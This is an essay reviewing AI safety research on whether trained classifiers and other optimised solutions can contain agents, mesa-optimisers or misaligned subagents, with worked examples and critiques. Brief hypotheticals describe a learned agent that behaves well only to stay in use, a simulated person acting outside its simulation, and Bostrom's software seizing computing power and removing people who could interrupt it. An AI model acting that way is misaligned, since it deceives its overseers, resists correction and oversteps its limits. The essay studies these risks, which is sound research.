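# Whether optimised solutions can contain agents, and how to reason about small probabilities of misaligned subagents

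## What it means for a solution to contain an agent

To make a program that reads handwritten digits, engineers collect several thousand labelled images and train a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent changes those numbers a little at a time so that the network mislabels fewer images, until it reads digits well. Nobody wrote the program that the trained network runs, and training adjusted it only according to how well it labelled images, so it could work internally in almost any way that produces good labels.

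AI safety researchers have asked whether such a program could contain an agent, meaning something with its own goals. This is probably far-fetched for a digit reader, but it is more plausible when the search is powerful, the candidates are long programs and the task is difficult. In the forum post *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the worry that an agent may predict well because only good predictors survive the search, and may stop predicting well under different conditions if bad predictions would serve its goals better.

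### Searches, solutions and tasks

A search process is any procedure that looks through candidate solutions and keeps those that score well. Examples include gradient descent, biological evolution, and brute-force search, which tries every candidate in turn. The solution is whatever the search process returns, and the selection criterion is the score by which it chooses, sometimes called the base objective.

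Digit reading is a non-temporal task because it maps one input, an image, to one output, a label, with no sequence of interactions to manage. A task whose answer is one fixed object is also non-temporal. An example is a linear program, where the goal is to find the quantities that maximise a weighted sum within certain limits. Suppose a workshop earns 30 on each chair and 50 on each table. A chair takes one hour and two planks, a table takes two hours and one plank, and the workshop has 40 hours and 50 planks. With x chairs and y tables, the task is to maximise 30x + 50y subject to x + 2y ≤ 40 and 2x + y ≤ 50, where x and y cannot be negative. The solution is a pair of numbers, x = 20 and y = 10, which gives earnings of 1,100.

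A bridge design is a third example. The search might score thousands of drawings by the load that a simulated bridge carries per tonne of steel, then return the best drawing. Playing chess or driving a car is different because each move changes the situation for the next one.

### Three definitions of an agent

The widest definition of an agent in this literature comes from *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018), a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post's main claim is that agents with the wrong aims rarely arise in tasks that involve no modelling of events through time. It defines an agent as a function that takes an input and an internal state (a memory) and returns an output and a new internal state, written (x, s) → (a, s′). This includes plants and bacteria, and the agent need not have consistent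 goals. The definition is broad because it is meant to cover practically everything that could be dangerous, so that a system outside it is very probably safe.

A turnstile that counts visitors also meets this definition, so the definition is better suited to ruling agents out than to identifying the ones that matter. The post contrasts agents with functions that have no memory, which leaves it unclear how to classify a program that plans elaborately on each input and forgets everything before the next. Such a program appears to have no memory from outside, but the loop inside it that steps through possible plans uses plenty of memory while it runs.

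*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a narrower definition based on a system's internal workings. It calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer, not the cap, did the searching. Hubinger later explained, in a comment on Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), that he reserves the word "agent" for an optimiser that searches over its own possible actions.

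Hubinger defended this attention to internals in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that people can say very little about what happens inside a neural network, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger replied with the example of a system trained on small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. The system might learn to head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behaviour on the training mazes wouldn't show which. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the two versions would go to different places. Behaviour in training also fails to distinguish a system that searches for ways to meet an objective from one that has a good stock of habits. Hubinger argued that which of these the engineers get depends on the internal structures the training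 procedure favours, and that they need to know what an optimiser looks like inside to reason about that.

This definition is hard to apply. When Filan asked how often trained networks are optimisers in this sense, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most systems of the time were not. Nobody could look inside them well enough to check. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics with little internal search, even though it appeared to be trying to win.

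Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, looked instead at what a system does to the world around it. His post distinguishes two meanings of "optimiser". A system can solve a computational optimisation problem, as a linear program solver does, or it can optimise its environment, as people do when they robustly take actions that push their surroundings in a certain direction. Skalse suggested calling the second kind of system "consequentialist" or "goal-directed". He compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. The difference between them is not power, since the first might be the better solver.

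One commenter who replied to Skalse did not accept the division. The commenter argued that a solver is a physical process that rearranges matter in a machine to reach an answer, so it already optimises its environment, and only good engineering keeps the effects small. Another commenter answered that every computer changes its surroundings just by running, but that optimising an environment means systematically bringing about a certain state of it. This answer seems right as a point about definitions, but it does not show that any particular machine stays within its intended bounds. Skalse agreed that people should examine that case by case.

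Abram Demski raised a different difficulty in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In his terms, a selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is and output one choice at the end. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every decision along it counts. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. If the missile steers by fixed formulae, the search-based definition excludes it, even if it keeps a simple model of where its target is. The definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. It includes a chess program, which searches over moves. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere before the level of a chess program. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that internal search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system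 to have a coherent objective.

The definitions give different verdicts on quite ordinary systems.

| System | Maps input and memory to output and new memory (classifier post) | Searches over its own actions (Hubinger) | Pushes its environment in a certain direction (Skalse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program solver | Yes while it runs, but it keeps nothing between problems | No, it searches over values of variables | No |
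| Tabular reinforcement learner | Yes | No, or only barely | Yes, within the environment it runs in |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Human | Yes | Yes, some of the time | Yes |

A tabular reinforcement learner is a simple program that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimate of the reward that will follow each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and it corrects the estimates as rewards come in. Skalse thinks such a program comes to steer its environment without running any internal optimisation algorithm. Picking the highest estimate for the current situation could itself be called a search over actions, but it would be a very small one, since it only compares numbers already in the table.

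Hubinger counted humans as real, though not central, examples of optimisers produced by a search process (evolution). When Filan pointed out that he himself spends much of his day on something like autopilot, Hubinger replied that a full search before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people do search and plan when they choose which strategies and habits to follow.

For safety purposes, the most useful sense of "agent" is the one closest to Skalse's, in which an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on its surroundings. An optimiser is a system that runs an optimisation algorithm internally, whether or not it steers anything outside itself. The linear program solver is therefore an optimiser but not an agent, while the tabular learner is an agent that hardly counts as an optimiser. Whether an optimiser can turn into an agent is a separate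 and disputed question. A later post, *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, draws a similar distinction between optimising for a goal and running a search as part of a task, but its author is unsure whether the distinction is real.

### Misaligned subagents

A misaligned subagent is an agent that is inside a solution and has aims that differ from the selection criterion. The classifier post gives the example of a search for a function that predicts what people will do, with each candidate scored by its accuracy. One way for a function to be very accurate is to simulate a person in great detail and report what the simulated person does as the prediction. The simulated person is an agent under any of the three definitions. He wants ordinary things, such as lunch or a quiet evening, and doesn't care whether the predictions are accurate. The function that contains him still scores extremely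 well, so nothing in the scoring would rule it out.

A subagent can be misaligned in this sense without doing harm. The simulated person does no damage as long as he keeps choosing what the real person would, but the score does not guarantee that he will. If he worked out that he was in a simulation, he might start choosing actions for their effects outside it, and his past accuracy would then be a poor guide to what he did next.

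A closely related term is mesa-optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues formed from the Greek for "below". A mesa-optimiser is a solution, found by a search process, that is itself an optimiser. They warn against confusing it with a subagent, because the term refers to the whole network and not to something that emerges within it. The distinction matters for the predictor with a simulated person inside, which may do no optimising as a whole even though one part of it is an agent.

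Search is not the only way to end up with such parts. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent as a physical system whose parts can work at cross purposes. In a companion essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe three ways this can happen. A system may hand out subgoals, as when a house-building program starts up a subagent whose only goal is to build stairs. It may fail to convey its overall goal, so that a subsystem learns to convince the rest of the system that it is doing its job instead of doing it. Or it may search a rich space of possibilities and find something that already optimises for an end of its own. Demski and Garrabrant think that careful design might deal with subsystems that people build or that a program explicitly starts up, but nobody designs the parts that a search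 finds.

The idea is older than the current terms for it. According to LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, an entry in the forum's wiki, Wei Dai brought up something similar on a mailing list on 31 December 2003. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described problem-solving software that begins to look like an agent as it manages its own search. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an online encyclopedia article that probably dates from 2016, used the name "daemon" for an optimiser that arises when something else optimises hard. Its standard example was humanity, because natural selection favoured organisms that replicated their DNA but produced brains that pursue other things. LessWrong's *Optimization daemons* lists two posts on daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. In May 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon,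 and the classifier post followed on 11 July. Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2019. They hoped to replace the word "daemon", which they thought carried anthropomorphic connotations from its origin in discussions of humans and evolution.

### Where an agent could sit

An agent could exist inside a solution while the solution computes, as the simulated person does, but a solution that computes nothing cannot contain one. The workshop's answer of 20 chairs and 10 tables, for example, is only a pair of numbers. According to the Arbital article, some programs are also probably too limited to contain an agent, however hard a search process optimises them. Its example is a three-layer neural network with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, though the article offers no proof.

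A solution that computes nothing may still produce an agent once people use it. A bridge drawing raises little concern, because a finished bridge doesn't act. But a search for the best warehouse robot design might return one that produces an agent when someone builds it, and a search for the best written plan for running a company might return one that produces an agent when someone carries it out. Checking these documents only for running computation would miss that possibility.

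The agent could also be the search process itself, whatever that process returns. Demski notes that a powerful search has to choose well which candidate to evaluate next, since every evaluation takes processing time. Some existing methods, called estimation-of-distribution algorithms, choose by modelling how scores vary across the candidates. Bostrom suggested a much more extreme case, in which software that plans its own search might settle on a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that Bostrom never explains the step from managing a computation to steering the outside world. If software can take that step, it can do so even while looking for something harmless, such as a bridge design or a production plan, because the harmlessness of the result doesn't limit what the software does to find it.

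## The argument that tasks without time rarely produce agents

Predicting what a person will do seems more likely to call for an agent than reading a digit does. *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* tries to explain why by tracing the risk to fairly complex modelling of events through time, which may be the whole task or only part of it.

The post is short and tentative. On 10 July 2018, everyone at MIRI's Summer Fellows Program had the whole day to write up ideas for the Alignment Forum, and this was one of the 28 posts that resulted. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects them. The post contains no experiments or proofs, and it uses "classifier" loosely, to include some question-answering systems. Of its six steps, the author labelled two as intuitions and the conclusion as a "claim / intuition".

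### The six steps

The argument starts with memory, which distinguishes agents from other functions under the post's wide definition. The author claimed that, given the same sequence of inputs, an agent performs better than a function without memory only if almost every input is highly correlated with the one before it. For example, remembering today's ice cream sales helps a shopkeeper forecast tomorrow's, because warm days tend to follow warm days, but remembering earlier tosses of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict the next one. The author also gave a looser version, in which memory helps only if it is good evidence for what will happen or what to do next.

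The next step is an assumption about searches. For most search processes that are powerful enough to find a good classifier, the author assumed that the chance of getting one with a misaligned subagent depends on how common such classifiers are among the good ones. The post expresses this as a formula. The version here is a reconstruction from the steps that rely on it, and the original notation may differ:

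P(search returns a classifier with a misaligned subagent) ≈ (good classifiers with a misaligned subagent) ÷ (all good classifiers)

If 10,000 classifiers reach the required accuracy and 20 of them contain a misaligned subagent, a search that is equally likely to select any of them has a 0.2% chance, roughly, of selecting one with a misaligned subagent. The author accepted that some search processes might favour one kind of classifier or the other, but thought equal likelihood was a reasonable starting assumption given how little anyone knew.

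The author inferred from the memory claim and this assumption that if most good classifiers for a task contain misaligned subagents, the task must include a subtask with highly correlated inputs, and doing that subtask very well must be important for classifying well. Conversely, if a task has no such subtask, most good classifiers for it do not contain misaligned subagents.

The author's first intuition was that such subtasks, whose inputs are correlated, very probably involve modelling how things change or interact through time, as in understanding a video or the meaning of a paragraph in a book. The second was that many interesting and difficult tasks do not depend on such modelling. The author concluded that, for those tasks, a search has a very low probability of finding a classifier with a misaligned subagent.

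### Digits, videos and replies

A network that reads digits receives one image at a time. If the images arrive in random order, each one gives no information about the next, so remembering earlier images doesn't help. The subtasks don't seem to need that memory either. The network might detect edges, combine them into strokes and loops, and work out which digit they form. The argument therefore implies a very low probability of a misaligned subagent. Hubinger and colleagues similarly held that training optimises image classifiers to make few errors, but that the classifiers generally do no optimising themselves.

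This result depends on how the images arrive. In a post office, successive digits may come from the same envelope, and a reader that records how this writer forms her sevens can do better on the next digit. That reader is then an agent by the post's definition, which is wide enough to include a turnstile that counts visitors. *Single-shot online sequence classification with unbounded quantum memory advantage* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. Its "agent" is a machine that takes one input at each time step, stores information about earlier inputs in a quantum memory and outputs a label. The paper aims to find the machine that classifies correctly with the least memory, and doesn't discuss what goals it might have.

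Describing a video in one sentence also has one input and one output, if the input is the whole clip. But the clip is a series of frames, each closely resembling the one before. Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out on the other side. A program that treats every frame separately would find a ball, then no ball, then a ball. To report that the ball went behind the sofa, the program has to carry information forward from earlier frames. Because memory helps here and the subtask involves change through time, the argument no longer gives a low probability of agents.

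It doesn't give a high probability either. A component that stores the ball's position and speed has a memory but no aims worth worrying about. The case is less clear if the clip shows a man who sees rain and goes back for his umbrella, because describing that well requires some model of what he wants.

Suppose a program receives the message "Can you take my shift on Saturday?" and has to predict a particular colleague's reply. This is again one input and one output, and the messages may come in random order from people who have never met. But the colleague thinks in several steps before she replies. She remembers that her sister is visiting, weighs this against a favour she owes, and looks for a polite way to refuse. A program that predicts her very accurately may have to go through similar steps. The post's example of a misaligned subagent is a simulated person inside a predictor, and Hubinger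 and colleagues also suggested that predicting human behaviour might require a process like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another.

A program could avoid all this by returning the most common reply to such requests. This program would be less accurate, so the risk also depends on how much accuracy the search requires.

All three tasks look non-temporal from the outside, so a task's outward form does not settle whether the argument covers it. Engineers would have to know which subtasks the good solutions perform, and for a difficult task they often won't. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that if people generated the training data, a model of people may help even when the task does not mention them. For example, some handwritten 1s look like 7s, and the label counted as correct is whichever one the human annotator chose. A search for the last fraction of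 a percent of accuracy might favour a solution with a crude model of the annotators' habits, or of how a pen moves across paper. Such a model is far from a simulated person, but this possibility suggests that fewer difficult tasks are free of time and people than the author supposed.

### Hubinger's objections and the author's replies

Hubinger disagreed with the argument in a comment under the post. He thought an agent might be the simpler solution even when its memory brings no benefit. He described such an agent as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and an optimisation process, which looks for outcomes with high scores. He argued that it is often much easier to specify these two things than every detail of the solution they lead to. A search over programs, in which he included gradient descent on a neural network, would then have a good chance of finding an agent.

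School timetables show why this is plausible. The rules for a good timetable, such as never putting a teacher in two rooms at once, and a procedure that swaps lessons until all the rules are satisfied would each fit on a page. A program that turned the list of teachers and classes into a finished timetable without trial and error would be much harder to write. Reading digits is different because nobody has a short rule for what makes a shape a 7. A program that searched for the best label would need to score each label against the image, and that scoring is already most of what reading a digit involves.

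Hubinger also objected that solutions with agents exist for every task, including classification. A function can start an agent, give it the classification task and return its answer. The candidates always include such a function unless engineers have explicitly removed agents from them. He therefore rejected both the inference about subtasks and the conclusion that depends on it.

The author attributed the disagreement about simplicity to different intuitions about how easy agents are to find. They expected agents to be harder to find than ordinary functions, because a function that does A is easier to find than one that does both A and B. The author agreed with Hubinger that the candidates will include some agents, but replied that because agents are harder to find, the search is very unlikely to return one, though the probability remains above zero.

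The reply about A and B works well against the function that starts up an agent. An agent that labels digits on request has to read digits, understand the request and decide to comply. The last two require extra machinery that doesn't improve the score.

The reply is weaker when a program does A by means of B. The timetabling program produces its timetable by searching, so removing the search would not leave a simpler program that still works. Programs that do A without B may be rarer or much longer than programs that do both. This is the comparison that matters, even though programs that do both can never outnumber all the programs that do A, since they are included in that total.

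Even so, Hubinger's point about simplicity supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. The timetabling program is an optimiser, like the solver that found the workshop's best mix of chairs and tables, but it is not an agent in the sense that matters most for safety, because it does not choose its outputs for their effects on its surroundings. And even if a function starts up an agent, that agent may not be misaligned. An agent that simply wants to label images correctly is aligned with the selection criterion. However, an agent that labels images correctly only because this keeps it in use would score just as well, so the score could not be used to tell them apart.

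### Gaps in the argument

The memory claim is false in its strict form. Suppose a program sees a series of fair coin tosses and must report after each one whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. The tosses are uncorrelated, yet from the second toss on, a program without memory is right only half the time, while a program with one bit of memory is always right. The author's looser version still holds, because the stored bit is good evidence for what to do next. But that version doesn't mention correlated inputs, which the inference about subtasks relies on.

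A more serious problem is that having no advantage does not make a kind of solution rare. Suppose that 1,000 digit readers reach the required accuracy of 98%, all with a score of exactly 98%, and that 900 of them contain a misaligned subagent. This is consistent with the memory claim, because the readers with subagents have no advantage and no subtask has correlated inputs. Yet under the post's assumption about searches, the chance of getting a misaligned subagent would be 90%. The numbers are invented, but the premises do not exclude them.

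An engineer can easily build a program that has memory but gains nothing from it, for example by taking a good digit reader and adding a counter that records how many images it has processed without affecting the labels. The new program is exactly as accurate as the old one, and it is an agent by the post's definition. The engineer could make thousands of variants in the same way, each with a different idle memory, and these would far outnumber the original. They are harmless, since an idle counter has no goals, but they show that many programs with memory can perform as well as one without it. Whether their number matters depends on how one counts programs, and in particular on whether longer programs count for less.

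Elementary probability shows which premise is missing. The share of good classifiers that contain a misaligned subagent is equal to

(share of all candidates that contain one) × (chance that a candidate with one is good) ÷ (chance that any candidate is good)

The memory claim bears only on the last two quantities and does not settle either. Almost every program in a large space of candidates is useless. A random program that contains a competent agent working on the task could be much more likely to succeed than one that doesn't, even if the best programs of both kinds are equally accurate. The six steps do not address how common subagents are among all candidates. The only support for thinking that they are rare is the author's remark about A and B, made in reply to a comment.

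The earlier steps also don't fully support the conclusion that the probability of a misaligned subagent is very low. When a task has no important subtask with correlated inputs, the inference about subtasks implies only that most good classifiers lack misaligned subagents, which would be true even if 40% of them had one.

The argument also assumes that a search is about as likely to return one good classifier as another. Gradient descent and evolution move in small steps from wherever they start, so they may never reach most of the solutions that would score well. *Selection processes for subagents*, a later forum post, describes evolution as an imperfect local search and remarks that humans seem far from the ideal blueprint for making genes persist. It discusses how training might favour networks made up of several subagents even when nothing about the training process is agent-like. If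 training can favour some internal structures over others, the share of good classifiers that contain a misaligned subagent may be a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one.

### Memory between inputs and work on a single input

The memory claim is about a sequence of inputs, but a program can also use memory while it works on one input and erase it before the next. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a program that receives a maze and outputs a path from start to finish. The program doesn't need to remember anything from one maze to the next, but if it searches by trying corridors and turning back at dead ends, it has to keep track of where it has been in the current maze.

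The author could answer that exploring the maze is a subtask with highly correlated inputs, because each position follows from the one before. This is a natural reading of the post, but it makes the condition extremely broad. The workshop's linear program would also meet it when solved with the simplex method, a standard method that moves between the corners of the region the limits allow. The method can start with no chairs and no tables, move to 20 tables, earning 1,000, and finish at 20 chairs and 10 tables, earning 1,100. Each step starts from the previous result, yet the problem involves no change over time. On this reading, nearly every program that takes more than a few steps has a subtask with correlated inputs, and the intuition that such subtasks model time is wrong.

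If "inputs" means only what comes from outside the program, the intuition is more plausible. But then the argument implies that a program is safe even if it plans at length on every input, as long as it forgets everything afterwards. Neither reading gives engineers a condition that is both easy to meet and reassuring.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on the absence of memory. It contrasts two ways of learning from data. Fitting a curve yields a fixed function that a system applies to each new input. A large neural network trained on complex data also applies a function, but its weights may develop structure that amounts to copying the data several times and modelling the effects of different choices. The copying is possible because one node can feed many nodes in the next layer. The paper cites Richens and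 colleagues (2025) as evidence that the network must in effect use a causal model of its environment, provided that a structured environment produced the data. It concludes that the distinction between agents and non-agents is a matter of degree.

None of this requires the network to remember anything between inputs. But the argument is theoretical, and a network that models the effects of choices does not necessarily prefer some effects to others.

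### What survives

Other researchers put less weight on time. Four months after the classifier post, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) noted in *Subsystem Alignment*, their essay for MIRI, that it is easier to write a program that finds a good machine translation system than to write the system directly. They expected that search could eventually go further, and warned that it might find something with a goal of its own. They did not limit this warning to tasks that involve modelling change.

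Hubinger and colleagues thought that diverse environments make optimisers more likely, so engineers might reduce the risk by keeping training tasks highly restricted. They also thought that tasks that do not benefit from modelling humans are less likely to produce optimisers. This is close to the classifier post's view of which tasks are safer, even though Hubinger had rejected the post's argument a year earlier. But Hubinger and colleagues only ranked some tasks as riskier than others, and they said that the conditions under which learning algorithms find optimisers were very poorly understood.

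A proof that certain tasks are safe would have been more valuable than a ranking. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, called for robust arguments that a given failure will not happen or is extremely unlikely. He considered the lack of such an argument the core of the problem, since nobody knew how to rule out misaligned mesa-optimisers. The classifier post attempts such an argument for a limited class of tasks but does not succeed.

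When a task needs no planning and no model of people or of changing situations, a subagent would add machinery without improving the score. This is still a good reason to worry less about a digit reader than about a program that predicts people's replies, but it is not enough to show that the digit reader's risk is very low in absolute terms. That would require knowing how common misaligned subagents are among the candidates and which candidates the search tends to reach, and the author offered only intuitions on both points.

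## When a solution does its own searching

A program that makes timetables by swapping lessons searches after it is given the list of teachers and classes. For a digit reader, gradient descent does the searching during training, and the finished network probably just applies the result. Hubinger and colleagues thought the relative advantages of these two arrangements help explain when a search process will return an optimiser.

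Optimisation can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. One hypothesis is that reaching a given standard consistently always takes some minimum number of bits. The search process can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the solution, or the solution can do it itself each time it runs.

Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time because simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of the time combined a trained network with a tree search, a hand-written procedure that tries out sequences of moves. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network without the hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search to play well.

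### The run-time optimisation model

Their model imagines a task with many instances, each of which requires a completely different way of acting. It uses four quantities:

- N is the number of instances.
- P is the total optimisation, in bits, that the search process can apply. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimisation, in bits, that the solution itself applies to each instance at run time.
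- f(x) is the optimisation, in bits, that the search process must spend to find a solution capable of applying x bits.

After spending f(x), the search process has P − f(x) bits left for tuning, which it has to spread over all N instances. The solution doesn't have to spread its own effort, because at run time it already faces a particular instance and can direct all x bits at it. Each instance therefore receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. The model assumes that the search process settles on the x that makes this total largest:

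x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to f(x) ≤ P

"Argmax" means the value of x that maximises the expression, and x* is that value. The condition prevents the search process from using more resources than it has.

Hubinger and colleagues left f unspecified. Suppose that f(x) = 10x², so that doubling the solution's search power takes four times as much optimisation, and that P = 100,000. A small increase in x raises the second term by the same amount and lowers the first by 20x/N times that amount, so the two effects balance at x = N/20.

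| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, run-time search adds only a quarter of a bit to a total of 10,000. With 1,000 instances, it supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With 10,000 instances, the formula N/20 gives 500, but finding a solution that powerful would take 2.5 million bits. The limit f(x) ≤ P caps x at 100, and the search process uses all of P to find a solution that searches.

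The result depends heavily on f. With f(x) = 10x², the first small amount of search takes almost no bits, which is unrealistic if half a search procedure finds nothing. Suppose instead that any working procedure needs 5,000 bits before it does anything useful. With 10 instances, search would then take 500 bits per instance and gain a quarter of a bit, so the best x would be zero. Search would become worthwhile at about 450 instances.

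The model also assumes that f does not depend on N, on the grounds that a search procedure looks much the same whatever task it serves. It treats a bit of tuning as equal in value to a bit of run-time search, and it leaves out the limit that available computing power places on x. Hubinger and colleagues themselves called it a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

The most important assumption for classifiers is that every instance needs its own way of acting. In digit reading, tuning that helps with one 7 helps with most other 7s, so N is small even with 10,000 images, and the model gives little reason to expect search. Random mazes fit the assumption much better, since the route through one is useless in the next. Hubinger and colleagues also applied the model to evolution. Natural selection has to spread its tuning over a very wide range of conditions, so the fixed responses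 of plants stay simple, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in each situation.

### Other factors that favour or discourage search

If the search process strongly favours short programs, it can select a program that does its own searching even when the task isn't diverse. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of training on a single maze. Suppose the maze has 5,000 junctions along the correct route, with two ways to go at each. A program that stores the route needs 5,000 bits for the turns alone. A program that tries corridors and turns back at dead ends might take 2,000 bits however large the maze is. The search process would then select the second program, which can also solve other mazes, even though training never required that.

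Compression requires structure to exploit, so a classifier learning random labels gains little from it. A lookup table that learns each output separately can never be an optimiser. In other cases, several features of training may push towards short descriptions, including penalties on large weights, weights shared between many parts of a network, and the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions. Evolution faces stronger pressure to compress, because DNA has to specify a whole brain indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

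Making a network smaller does not reliably make it less likely to search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search algorithms, but a smaller one has to get more performance out of each weight, which favours compressed solutions such as search.

Even if a search algorithm would score well, gradient descent and evolution may never find one. Both methods proceed by small improvements, so they need a path on which performance rises at almost every step. If a search algorithm brings no benefit until most of it is in place, there may be no such path.

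Working memory makes search easier because a solution can store partial results and continue from them. This differs from the 2018 claim about memory, which concerned what one input reveals about the next.

A penalty on run time should have the opposite effect, because it favours working out good habits during the search process over leaving that work to the solution. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests a possible exception. An animal that must fight or flee, but doesn't yet know how fast the predator is, might do best to prepare both plans in parallel and choose at the last moment. Time pressure could then favour two planning modules over one. The post offers this as speculation and proposes an experiment to test it.

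Engineers can influence some of these factors directly. If they write a tree search into the system, the network gains less by learning one. They can also divide a broad job among many narrow systems, so that each handles less variety. Data about people is harder to deal with. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that can reason about how people plan could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own planning.

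### The objection from limited computation

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, disputes the argument from compression. It defines search as evaluating multiple candidates before returning the best one. It accepts that the shortest program for a task is often a search, but points out that description length doesn't account for running time. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order is very short but extremely slow.

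Gradient descent works under a different constraint. The post's example is a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses on a bad candidate is unavailable for a better set of habits. The author also doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the lost computation.

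In chess, an exhaustive search would have to be very shallow to fit the post's budget of 5 billion operations, because the number of positions grows quickly with depth. If each position allows 30 moves, a search six moves deep, counting both players' moves, reaches 729 million positions, which leaves about seven operations to judge each one. A search three moves deep leaves about 185,000 operations per position.

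The author allowed some exceptions. Gradient descent might still learn to control things without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does. It might also learn search in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes, where habits would save little computation.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whom the post had quoted, replied that this picture of search was too narrow. In his view, a search process takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and an efficient one rarely tests complete candidates. Someone planning a drive from Lisbon to Warsaw breaks it into legs and plans each leg the same way as the whole. They also use rules of thumb that work for almost any journey, such as heading roughly towards the destination. A network could store one such procedure and apply it to many subproblems, which would take little space and fairly little computation.

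The author answered that people who compare a few dozen possibilities are not doing much searching, and that Wentworth's definition would even include standard methods for solving linear equations directly. Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. *Searching for Search*, another forum post, warns that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples imply. But the two sides also had different expectations of trained networks. The author guessed, with some hesitation, that the policy network of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, does not search. This network proposes moves before the hand-written tree search begins.

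The objection implies that a network that has to answer quickly is unlikely to search exhaustively, especially if the task has useful shortcuts. It is weaker against selective search, or when a network can run as long as it needs.

### A classifier that learned to search

Experiments can test whether a system searches, whether it plans, or whether its aim differs from the selection criterion, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A system can search through values of variables without planning any actions, and it can plan extremely well towards the goal that training rewarded. To detect a different aim, experimenters have to separate the criterion from whatever accompanied it in training, as in Hubinger's larger maze, where the green arrow is no longer at the exit.

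Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify satisfiability (SAT) problems as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every condition. Suppose a host wants either Ann or Bob at dinner, but not both. Inviting only Ann works, so the problem is satisfiable. If Ann and Bob also each refuse to come without the other, no guest list works, so the problem is unsatisfiable.

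NeuroSAT was trained only on labels, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and never on a set of values that worked. The training problems had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not. The two problems in a pair differed only in whether one condition listed a particular variable as true or false, so crude statistics could not tell them apart. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each condition and for the true and false versions of each variable. It updates these lists by passing messages between related ones, and in training it did this for 26 rounds on each problem.

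NeuroSAT correctly labelled 85% of new problems with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Its output starts as "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. On the satisfiable problems it gets right, the output stays there for several rounds and then suddenly switches to "satisfiable" with very high confidence. After the switch, the internal lists for the variables fall into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues read one cluster as true and the other as false, which gave them working solutions to 70% of all the satisfiable problems.

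The network could solve harder problems when it ran for more rounds. On satisfiable problems with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in 26 rounds, the number used in training, and 25% in four times as many rounds. Selsam and colleagues also turned puzzles about small graphs into SAT problems, such as whether a few colours are enough to colour every point differently from its neighbours. After 512 rounds, they recovered solutions to 85% of 4,888 satisfiable puzzles, although NeuroSAT had trained only on random problems.

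This is good evidence that a classifier can search, even on a task that involves no events through time. Memorised patterns from problems with 40 variables would not explain why further rounds produce solutions to problems with 200. However, Selsam and colleagues did not work out the algorithm, so it is unclear whether NeuroSAT explicitly represents an objective, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. The experiment also does not show an aim that departs from the selection criterion, because NeuroSAT produces correct labels by finding values for the variables, even though nobody asked for those values.

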